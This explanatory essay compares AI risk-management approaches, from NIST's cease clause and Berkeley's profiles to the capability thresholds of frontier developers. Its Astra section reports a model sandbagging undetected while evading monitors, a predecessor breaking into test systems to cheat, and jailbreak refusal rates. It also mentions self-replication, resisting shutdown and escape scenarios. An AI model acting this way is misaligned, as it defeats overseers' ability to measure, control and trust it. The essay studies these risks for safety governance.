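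In its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST changed the third example to "large-scale risks could occur", as quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). "Could occur" covers unlikely events more clearly than "are present" does, though NIST still gives no minimum probability. But "large-scale" is also broader than "catastrophic", and almost any widely used system could do some large-scale harm, so under a literal reading even more systems would now have to stop.

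The 2024 profile also advises organizations to plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. They need a plan to stop "in a safe manner", because a hospital that loses its triage software overnight may harm patients. A company without a plan can also more easily justify leaving a dangerous system running.

A company should apply the clause before it ranks any risks. Otherwise, an assessor may rate a rare catastrophe Low, and the entry may never reach anyone with the authority to halt the system. The clause would fit naturally in Manage 1.1, where an organization determines whether development or deployment should proceed, but NIST didn't include it there.

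### Early recommendations to NIST

In 2022, Barrett and colleagues, who later wrote the clause into Manage 1.1, observed that NIST had treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They assumed the agency lacked the resources to write such guidance for the first version of the framework, so they drafted some themselves.

They recommended that organizations look for unintended uses and misuses of their systems, include catastrophic-risk factors in their assessments, and report those factors to others. They provided a list of impacts to consider for Map 1.1 and an extended version of NIST's impact scale for Map 5.1. Where nobody can yet measure a risk's probability or consequences, they wanted at least a process that someone could check. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had looked for ways its model might help people build weapons,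 even if the auditor couldn't tell whether the company's estimate was right.

These recommendations improve the information used in the ranking but don't change the ranking rule. A company could follow them, describe a catastrophe in detail, and still rank it last under Manage 1.2 because it seemed unlikely. Barrett and colleagues left the rule unchanged partly because they wanted guidance that was easy to use, imposed no unreasonable costs and fitted companies' existing risk management. Adding a row to an existing form meets those criteria more easily than adding a rule that could require a company to cancel a product.

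The four 2022 researchers left cutting-edge general-purpose AI for later and recommended that NIST publish a profile for it. All four then joined a team at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity that wrote its own profile.

### The Berkeley profile for general-purpose models

Version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile came out in January 2025. Barrett and colleagues expected to update it about once a year, but no later version appears to have followed. They wrote it mainly for developers of the largest models, and it supplements the AI RMF outcome by outcome:

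| AI RMF outcome | Guidance on severe, irreversible or hard-to-measure harms |
|---|---|
| Map 1.1 (context) | Identify foreseeable misuses, such as help with biological weapons, and factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society |
| Map 1.5 (risk tolerance) | Set thresholds to prevent risks with a "substantial probability" of inadequately mitigated significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes |
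| Map 5.1 (likelihood and magnitude) | Consider the magnitude of impacts, "not just their likelihood", particularly for impacts with "irreversible effects and catastrophic magnitude" |
| Measure 1.1 (choice of measurements) | Do not ignore a risk because it is difficult to measure, especially if it could be severe or catastrophic |
| Measure 3.2 (hard-to-measure risks) | Track such risks even if only in words, for example in a risk register |
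| Manage 1.1 (whether to proceed) | Apply the Map 1.5 thresholds and NIST's cease clause to major go/no-go decisions |
| Manage 1.2 (ranking) | Use both impact and likelihood "as appropriate", and do not ignore risks that are difficult to assess |
| Manage 1.3 (responses) | Increase training compute in small steps, test after each one, and consider giving a system only the capabilities and access it needs |

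The entry for Manage 1.1 matters most because Barrett and colleagues use it to attach NIST's cease clause to a decision that a company makes anyway, such as whether to fund a large training run. NIST put the clause in an introductory chapter, where no particular person has to act on it. Barrett and colleagues interpret NIST as strongly suggesting that catastrophic risks are unacceptable.

However, the phrase "substantial probability" makes the threshold depend on likelihood again. In ordinary English, a one in 10,000 chance is not substantial, so a company could decide that the million-death model is below the threshold. In that respect, the Berkeley threshold is weaker than a literal reading of NIST's clause. One could argue that a much smaller chance counts as substantial when the outcome is a million deaths than when it is rain, but the profile gives no figure for either kind of outcome,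 so a company has to choose its own. The threshold covers significant, severe and catastrophic outcomes under Map 1.5, but the version under Manage 1.1 mentions only catastrophic ones.

Barrett and colleagues partly make up for this with a *margin of safety*. For models that might have unknown abilities, they suggest that developers leave a buffer between the worst plausible failure and the unacceptable level. Engineers do the same when they build a bridge to hold several times its expected load. If a company's limit were a one in a million chance and it wanted a tenfold margin, it would proceed only with an estimate below one in 10 million. That margin protects against moderate errors, but not against an estimate that is too low by a factor of a thousand.

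The guidance on training compute does not require an estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers no more than triple compute between steps, testing the model after each increase. A developer that wanted to use 100 times as much compute would need at least five steps, since four threefold increases give only 81 times. The small steps are meant to help testers notice a dangerous ability while it is still partly formed. If the ability appears suddenly within one step, they will find it only after the model has it.

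The wording under Map 5.1 singles out only impacts that are both irreversible and catastrophic, so the permanent loss of a small company's records would get no special attention. That is sensible, because small permanent losses happen all the time and would outnumber the exceptional risks on any list that included them.

Barrett and colleagues are stricter about publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible because the developer can't shut down the systems that other people build with them. Under Manage 2.4, a developer that plans to publish weights should start with a restricted release, wait long enough to see whether substantial harm emerges, and publish only once it is sufficiently confident that it has managed the risks. This leaves the developer free to decide against publishing. The rule is also easier to apply than one about irreversible harm, because a company knows when it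 is about to publish weights but may not know when a harm has become permanent.

Once a system has passed the go/no-go decision, assessors prioritize its remaining risks under an almost unchanged Manage 1.2. They therefore go back to ranking a catastrophe whose probability was too low to count as "substantial" alongside problems such as billing errors, although Barrett and colleagues at least ask them to consider magnitude.

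### The test on four models

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (December 2023) describes how Barrett, Newman and colleagues tested an earlier version of their profile on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, then leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They had identified nine steps as the minimum for developers, including setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, checking whether a model could have catastrophic impacts, and tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. For each model, they rated how far the developer had fulfilled each step as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear where they found too little information.

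They worked as outsiders after the models had come out and used only public information, so a developer could get an Unclear for a thorough assessment of catastrophic risks that it never published, or might do well by publishing a polished account of a weak one. The exercise showed that outsiders can turn the steps into ratings, and it gives developers concrete examples of what each step involves.

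The retrospective test couldn't show whether the profile's steps change decisions. To find out, a developer would have to use the profile while building a model and record whether doing so moved any risk up the list or stopped any release. Berkeley published another retrospective test alongside version 1.1, covering newer models, but it can't answer that question either.

Barrett and colleagues thought voluntary guidance was not enough and argued for making such standards mandatory. They cited the leadership upheaval at OpenAI in late 2023 as a sign of how fragile commitments are when they depend on executives' support. This is especially relevant to a rule about stopping, because a company gives up the most by stopping when its executives most want to continue.

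### A separate profile for agents

In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues left most guidance on AI agents for later because too little was known about how such systems worked in practice. They gave one example of a threshold, under which a company could refuse to develop or deploy an agent that could cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation, and had a substantial chance of not following human intentions in ways nobody could adequately prevent or detect. A company can apply this rule without estimating how often a catastrophe would result, although it must still judge what counts as a substantial chance.

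PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the fuller guidance, a 67-page profile released in February 2026 by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. Their premise is that traditional approaches, which center on the model, can't adequately address systems that make independent decisions and generate or pursue their own goals along the way.

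If a company assesses a model that can only answer questions, it may reasonably find no path to a disaster. The same model poses a different risk when it has a bank account, a web browser and permission to run code. Because a risk register with one row per model would not show this difference, the company could use one row for each combination of model, tools and permissions, though the list would be much longer.

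### Floors, severity-first rules and separate registers

The guidance from NIST and the Berkeley researchers mainly helps an organization decide whether a system may go ahead. The organization also needs a way to handle the severe risks of the systems it approves, and safety engineers have tried several.

A *floor* sets a minimum rating for severe risks, however unlikely they are. MIL-STD-882E, the current US military safety standard, has a severity category called catastrophic, its highest, which covers hazards that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, at least $10 million in losses or significant irreversible environmental damage. Significant but reversible environmental damage goes one category lower, so permanence directly affects the severity rating. The standard rates a catastrophic hazard as a Medium risk even at the lowest probability rating, "improbable". Engineers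 can get below Medium only by eliminating the hazard, since arguing that it has become even less likely doesn't change the rating. NIST's SP 800-30 grid, by comparison, rates the equivalent combination as Low.

Even with this floor, an improbable hazard that could kill someone gets the same Medium rating as one that could only make someone miss a day of work. Defense Department rules let a program manager accept both medium and low risks, so the floor raises the hazard's rating without requiring anyone more senior to review it.

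Under a *severity-first rule*, severity alone can set a risk's priority. In the strictest version, an organization sorts its risks by severity and uses likelihood only to break ties. In 2019, American and German car industry associations adopted a softer version, replacing the risk priority number with tables of *Action Priority*. Engineers still rate each failure's severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the priority (High, Medium or Low) for that combination instead of multiplying the ratings. The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

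If the brake failure is instead rated 10, 2 and 7 and the rattling panel 3, 7 and 7, the old method still puts the rattle first, by 147 to 140. But in the Action Priority tables for product design, the brake failure is High and the rattle is Low.

But the tables still assign Low priority to a failure with severity 10 if its occurrence rating is 1. In the handbook, a 1 means roughly that the design has made the failure impossible, which is even harder to justify for an AI system than for a brake. An AI developer that used 1 to mean "we have never seen this" would give low priority to severe failures that are still possible, which is the problem the tables were supposed to solve.

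A *separate register* takes catastrophic risks out of the main list and judges them by other criteria. It could differ from an ordinary register like this:

| | Ordinary register | Separate register |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Any identified risk | A plausible path to harm above a stated size |
| Likelihood | One rating | A range, a period and a strength-of-knowledge rating |
| Main question | Which risk comes first? | May the system continue, and under what limits? |
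| Decision-maker | The team or its manager | A senior executive, with advice from an independent reviewer |
| Removal | A low enough rating | Evidence that the path is closed |

The Berkeley profile goes about halfway. It has separate criteria for unacceptable risks, but its advice on registers doesn't call for a second list.

Koessler and Schuett offer two more options. A company could give consequence more weight than likelihood, or rate vulnerability instead of likelihood.

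Giving severity extra weight does not always rank a rare catastrophe above a frequent moderate harm. Suppose that, on five-level scales, the catastrophe has likelihood 1 and severity 5, and the moderate harm has likelihood 5 and severity 3. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the catastrophe and 15 for the moderate harm. Squaring severity first gives 25 and 45, and cubing it gives 125 and 135. The catastrophe ranks first only when severity is raised to the fourth power, which gives 625 and 405. If the company adds the ratings instead of multiplying them, counting severity three times is enough (16 against 14). Because the ratings are only labels, the company can always choose a formula that ranks first whichever risk it already wanted to prioritize.

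Rating vulnerability works better for events without a record. Vulnerability usually means how poorly existing defenses would stop a threat. A developer can test whether an agent can escape its restricted environment without knowing how often it will try. But vulnerability is only part of likelihood. Most houses are completely vulnerable to meteorites, but owners don't need to worry because meteorites so rarely hit houses. A company that rated only severity and vulnerability would put every undefended disaster at the top, however unlikely it was.

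### Two risks under each design

Suppose a developer runs a customer-service agent that pays out wrong refunds 12 times a year, at $200,000 each time. The developer also has a more capable agent that could escape the developer's control and cause a million deaths. One assessor puts the annual chance of that at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 10 million. The table values each death at $10 million and assumes both agents are in service for a year. All the figures are invented.

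| Method | Catastrophe, 1 in 10,000 | Catastrophe, 1 in 10 million | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| SP 800-30 grid, likelihood rated directly | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Floor (MIL-STD-882E) | Serious | Medium | Serious |
| Strict severity-first rule | First | First | Second |
| Separate register | Own review | Own review | Ordinary ranking |

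The refunds rank first on the SP 800-30 grid whichever assessor is right. If the chance is one in 10,000, this ranking puts a loss of $2.4 million ahead of one more than 400 times as large.

The floor produces a tie in one case and puts the refunds first in the other. A floor can only keep the catastrophe from falling to the bottom of the ranking, so a manager who works through the Serious risks and runs out of money may still never reach it.

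The severity-first rule puts the catastrophe first in both cases. If its chance is one in 10 million, this ranking is wrong by expected loss, because the two risks are equal at about one in 4 million. But this mistake only delays work on a risk with an expected loss of $2.4 million, while the opposite mistake delays work on one with an expected loss of $1 billion. If the two assessors are equally likely to be right, the average expected loss from the catastrophe is about $500 million, so the developer should deal with it first, provided that it can do something useful about it.

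This argument is weaker at extremely low probabilities. If the chance of the catastrophe were one in 10 billion, its expected loss would be $1,000 a year, but a strict severity-first rule would still rank it above the refunds. The rule would also rank any story with enough deaths above them, however implausible, which leaves the organization open to Pascal's mugging. It needs a condition that a risk must meet before the rule applies, such as a plausible path to the catastrophe that a reviewer can examine.

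If catastrophic risks have a separate register, nobody has to compare the two agents' risks directly. Reviewers rank the wrong refunds against other ordinary problems. For the catastrophe, they ask why the assessors disagree, what could stop the agent from causing it, and whether the agent should keep running until those answers are known. These questions are more useful than asking whether an escape is worse than a wrong refund. The developer still has only one budget, so an executive eventually has to decide how much to spend on each register.

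### Cliff edges

Treating catastrophic risks separately requires a cutoff, and any cutoff treats nearly identical risks differently. Suppose a company keeps a separate register, reviewed by senior executives, for risks of 1,000 or more deaths. A 1 percent chance of 900 deaths stays on the ordinary list, while a one in 100,000 chance of 1,100 deaths goes to the executives. The expected deaths are 9 and 0.011, so the executives review the risk that is about 800 times smaller.

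Every category has edges, including the cells of a risk matrix, but the objection is stronger here because more depends on the category. If a system must stop when it crosses the line, a small change in an estimate of deaths could be worth billions of dollars to the company.

A better answer is to make the consequences gradual. Entry to the register could trigger a review, and only a bad result would trigger a halt. The company can also compare the upper end of a range with the threshold, instead of the midpoint, so that a harm of "100 to 10,000 deaths" qualifies. The ordinary list should still be used for serious risks, so the 1 percent chance of 900 deaths should be at the top of it and get prompt treatment.

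### Labels that people inflate or avoid

When the "catastrophic" label determines funding or approval, people have a reason to manipulate it. A team can describe its problem as potentially catastrophic to get a larger budget. Teams that want to launch can avoid the label by arguing that the worst case is only severe, or by dividing one catastrophe into several smaller ones. Avoiding the label is probably more dangerous than exaggerating a risk, because reviewers may notice the exaggeration but won't review a risk that never enters the register.

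A harsh rule makes people more likely to avoid recording catastrophic risks. If NIST's clause is read literally, an engineer who wrote "catastrophic risk present" would be telling the company to stop work. Few people would write that lightly, and some would never write it. Adding a risk to the catastrophic category should therefore be easy, and removing one should require evidence.

People who gain from a risk rating shouldn't be the ones who assign it. Under Map 5.2 of the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues recommend independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and repeat NIST's suggestion that a team independent of design and development should assess impacts. Independent review costs money, and a reviewer whom the company pays may still want to please it. An outside reviewer can also miss what an engineer on the project would notice, so the company needs a way for engineers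 to add entries without their manager's approval.

### Attention to present harms

Critics of work on catastrophic AI risk often argue that it draws attention and money away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, fraud and invasion of privacy. A separate register for catastrophic risks could make this worse by leading executives to spend their meetings on disasters that may never happen, while junior staff handle the cases of people who have already lost money or been wrongly refused a job.

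Barrett and colleagues replied in 2022 that the two kinds of harm overlap, because some large-scale risks consist of many individual harms that accumulate or share a cause, and because disadvantaged people often suffer most in a catastrophe. Both points are right, but work on the two kinds of harm still competes for resources. An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model can help design a pathogen has less time to check a hiring tool for bias.

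Shared safeguards reduce the conflict. If the developer in the example monitored its agents' actions and limited their permissions, it might prevent wrong refunds and also make an escape less likely. Where safeguards don't overlap, the developer can reserve a share of its staff and budget for each list and publish the split so that outsiders can object. NIST's clause also covers present harms, because its examples include severe harms that are actually occurring. An organization that stops a system for a possible catastrophe but keeps running one that is already doing severe harm is following only part of the clause.

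### Ranking within the separate group

A special category is useful only if most risks are outside it. If a developer included every kind of AI risk to which the Delphi panel gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the separate register would hold three-quarters of the panel's list, all with the same label. Action Priority has a similar weakness, since it can rate many entries High without ranking them.

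The main decision, whether a system may continue, doesn't require a ranking. A company can decide this for each system separately, as the cease clause requires, and stop every system that fails.

The company still needs to rank the scenarios within the group to decide what to work on next. It can go back to quantities for this, because these scenarios no longer compete with frequent small harms that an assessor can measure much better. Barrett and colleagues suggest rating impacts in words first, then estimating them in numbers, such as deaths or years of healthy life lost, to find out which scenarios are orders of magnitude larger than others. A logarithmic scale is precise enough for this, though the ranking also depends on how likely each scenario is.

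Where the company can't estimate those chances, it can prioritize work that addresses an imminent irreversible step, adds a safeguard against several paths to catastrophe, or could change a decision. It should address the risks of releasing a model's weights next week before a somewhat larger danger from a model that is a year from completion, because it can study the second danger later but can't take back the weights.

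## Capability thresholds used in place of likelihood ratings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base many of their safety decisions on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger predefined safeguards when a model reaches them. They do this because testers can find out whether a new AI model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but nobody can say how likely it is to contribute to a million deaths.

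A company sets and uses a threshold in five steps:

1. It picks a severe outcome, such as a deliberately started pandemic.
2. It works out how someone could cause that outcome and what makes this hard today.
3. It describes an ability that would make the hard part materially easier.
4. It tests new models for that ability.
5. If a model has the ability, the company applies safeguards that it tied to the threshold in advance.

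Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include troubleshooting in the laboratory. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has to secure it during development and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it.

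### The part of likelihood that a test measures

The invented attack in four stages, with its yearly chance of 0.2 percent, shows how much of a likelihood estimate such a test can supply:

| Stage | Estimate | What a capability test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Groups capable of trying | 200 | Some evidence, since a helpful model could make more groups capable |
| Groups that make an attempt in a given year | 1% | Nothing |
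| Attempts that succeed | 2% | Whether the model can help, but not whether DNA suppliers or the police would stop the attempt |
| Successes that reach catastrophic scale | 5% | Whether the model can help design a worse weapon, but not how well hospitals would cope |

Suppose a model doubles the success rate of two kinds of catastrophic attack, from 2 to 4 percent. Groups attempt one kind twice a year and the other once in ten years. The model then adds about 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe from the common attack and 0.2 points from the rare one. It could cross a capability threshold for both, even though it adds about 20 times as much risk from the common attack.

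Jackson and colleagues therefore describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". They point out that a company can't tell from a capability threshold how large the risk is, or whether its safeguards are in proportion to it.

### How the frameworks choose their risks

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new (nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these five criteria concerns how likely the harm is. "Plausible" means only that someone can identify a path from the model to the harm, so a one in ten chance and a one in ten million chance both qualify. The criteria therefore come close to a rule that puts severity first among risks that pass an initial screen.

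Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, and an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient.

The other developers' frameworks have a similar structure. The table compares them with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The comparison uses the 2025 versions of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and EU documents, and version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026.

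| Framework | Main risks | Size of harm | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Judging whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated AI research | Catastrophic | Descriptions of overall risk in words, in separate risk reports |
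| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Severe | Some thresholds refer to additional expected harm, without a figure |
| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Systemic, meaning large enough to affect society | Signatories estimate it for each risk |

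The EU code treats likelihood most formally. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may present the estimates in a risk matrix or another format. But they decide whether a risk is acceptable by using tiers defined by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates to the tiers, but for the four risks in the table, the tiers must include capabilities. A developer could therefore enter "unlikely" in its matrix and still have to act because its model had reached a tier. The developer sets the tiers itself, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allows a safety margin.

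### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

A company that uses capability thresholds still has to decide where to set them. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first state how much risk they would accept. They could use this *risk threshold* to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

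Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of the four-stage attack. If that chance is 0.2 percent without the model, the model may raise it by at most half, to 0.3 percent. If the model affects only the success rate, that rate may rise from 2 percent to at most 3 percent. The company can then look for a way to test whether a model gives that much help.

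The derivation makes explicit a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Allowing an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual probability for an attack that kills a million people means accepting 1,000 more expected deaths a year, which few executives would want to defend in public. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that deciding what risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgment, so under the AI Act neither a company's safety team nor its managers should decide it alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds.

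The derivation also shows how uncertain the numbers are. The range for the four-stage example ran from 0.02 to 1.8 percent. Under the same risk threshold, a model could multiply the success rate by six if the true figure were at the bottom of that range, but could raise it by less than 6 percent if the figure were at the top. Even the randomized trial of novices in the laboratory could not show whether a model had crossed the middle limit, a factor of 1.5, because the trial's interval extended well above and below it.

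Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity addressed the same question in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). An *intolerable-risk threshold* marks a risk that a company should prevent altogether instead of managing. The paper recommends comparing the risk with and without the model available, estimating both likelihood and severity, and leaving a margin of safety. It also recommends that people outside the company help set the limits, and it covers deception, discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

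Developers have adopted the capability half of these proposals. Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that thresholds were still largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. They say the phrase "meaningful uplift," for example, identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. The Bayesian-network proposal they review would replace such phrases with probabilities that could trigger a pause or an audit.

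### The case for leaving likelihood out

Developers have a good reason to keep likelihood out of the trigger. If a sixfold increase in attackers' success and almost no increase are both defensible estimates, a company under pressure to release a model can choose the one that permits release. A working cyberattack that the model produced in a test is much harder to dispute. A company can also run the test before anyone has been hurt. OpenAI notes that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

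This is a strong argument against dropping safeguards because a likelihood estimate is low. But developers can't avoid likelihood entirely, because they use it to choose the thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices with known threats, while its Critical threshold includes help for experts with new ones. One reason to worry about novices is that they far outnumber experts, which matters only because it affects how many people might try to cause harm. An explicit estimate, even a rough one, would let outsiders question that reasoning.

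### Astra and the burden of proof

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's 2025 rule was to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

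OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at this level. Although it had only preliminary results and experts' assessments, the company tightened security around Astra, began monitoring every use of it as an agent, and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements.

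"Cannot rule out" is a lower bar than the one in the framework, where OpenAI committed in 2025 to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. If testers put the chance that a model is Critical at 10 percent, it doesn't appear likely to be Critical, but they can't rule it out. Under the August approach, the company restricts the model first and has to show that the model lacks the ability before lifting the restrictions.

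If strict controls cost $40 million and would prevent an expected loss of $2 billion from running a Critical model without them, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2 percent. The company still needs to estimate a probability, but it is the probability that the model has a particular ability, which testers can investigate in weeks.

Like NIST's cease clause, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model if read literally. A company has to decide how much evidence is enough to treat a model as over the threshold, and OpenAI gave no figure. If the company requires too little, it will use a lot of computing power on safeguards for models that don't need them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

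On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model as Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

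These published examples cover only a few systems, while one condition requires "many" and the other requires a new kind of attack. OpenAI based the designation on all the evidence together, as its framework allows, and any error would be on the side of caution.

In the meantime, OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met its stricter controls. This fits the 2025 rule only if those controls count as the Critical standard, which OpenAI had not yet specified. It released the model on September 3 but gave only a smaller group access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

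Once OpenAI had established the ability, the decision depended on how likely the safeguards were to hold. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one past Astra. The chance of doing harm should be lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and looks for suspicious accounts.

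OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack without a malicious user. It gave them very hard tasks and left a way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Unlike capability tests, these tests show what a model tries to do, but only in the situations that testers thought to create.

OpenAI later extended the same burden of proof to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, a full argument with evidence, as used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November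 a model needed a safety review to advance from each stage to the next, and that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

### A threshold that Opus 5.5 did not reach

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. CB-2 concerns helping make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

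A few convincing demonstrations can show that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks one, testers must argue that they would have found it. Suppose a model fails a task in all 50 trials. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. At that rate, a group that made 50 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A company that required proof that the model had reached CB-2 would clear it, while a company that required evidence ruling CB-2 out might not.

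Capability thresholds also cause range compression, because the label doesn't show how close a model is to the next threshold. A model that barely reaches CB-1 and one that falls just short of CB-2 are both labeled CB-1, although the second could be much more dangerous.

A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This weakens any later finding that a similar model has *not* reached a threshold. It doesn't weaken the finding that Astra is Critical, because a model can't fake a working attack. OpenAI planned for sandbagging in 2025 by treating test results as a lower bound on ability and, if it found sandbagging, using a cautious upper bound instead, though that bound is hard to set when the model may be hiding the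 ability.

### Risks that have no threshold

Capability thresholds don't rank risks against each other. If a model reaches High in both biology and cybersecurity, a company with one team of safety engineers can't tell from the labels which risk to assign them to first. Jackson and colleagues write that current methods can't support comparisons of risks across different fields. OpenAI does set some priorities by severity. For instance, it tests for biological abilities before chemical ones because biological threats could be worse.

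Other risks have no threshold because no test for them exists. A capability that fails OpenAI's "measurable" criterion can become a *research category*, which the company studies further. In 2025 these categories included a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its own safeguards. They have no High or Critical level of their own, but a dangerous model may need additional safeguards if it also has one of these abilities.

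Some harms don't depend on any single ability. The Delphi panel put competitive dynamics and the centralization of power among its five most severe risks, but no developer can test a model for either because they come from what companies and governments do with AI. Gradual harms can also fail to meet OpenAI's requirement that the damage be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company that worked only from its thresholds would miss these risks, so it needs another process to find and rank them.

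### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

The company that wants to sell a model usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides how to respond. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the results and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Outsiders also test a model when OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo.

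Outsiders can find it hard to verify even whether a company has a team doing this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Vague wording leaves more to the judgment of whoever makes the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, notes that the High cyber threshold depends on a model "automating" attacks, although a model might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated anything. The critique also says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse work.

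### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

A developer can change its own framework. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined catastrophic risk to include severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". In 2025 the company changed "many individuals" to thousands of people, so a disaster that killed 300 would no longer clearly count as catastrophic based on deaths alone.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework that year. The earlier Critical threshold covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through usage policies and misuse investigations. In *OpenAI Preparedness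 Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and argued that OpenAI must still respond to the problem even if society needs to respond too. Manipulation has since reappeared in a separate document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026).

The 2025 text also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. This has some logic, because withholding an ability that attackers can get elsewhere prevents less harm. But if several developers each compare themselves with the least careful one, they could all loosen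 their safeguards, and each could describe its own contribution to the risk as small.

Revision can also make a framework stricter and lets a company correct early mistakes, but the timing matters. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI was still promising to revise it, and Astra reached Critical under the old text. No new version appears to have come out by early December. A company that rewrites a threshold while one of its models is close to it has an obvious interest in the result, so it would be safer if such changes could only tighten the rule for that model.

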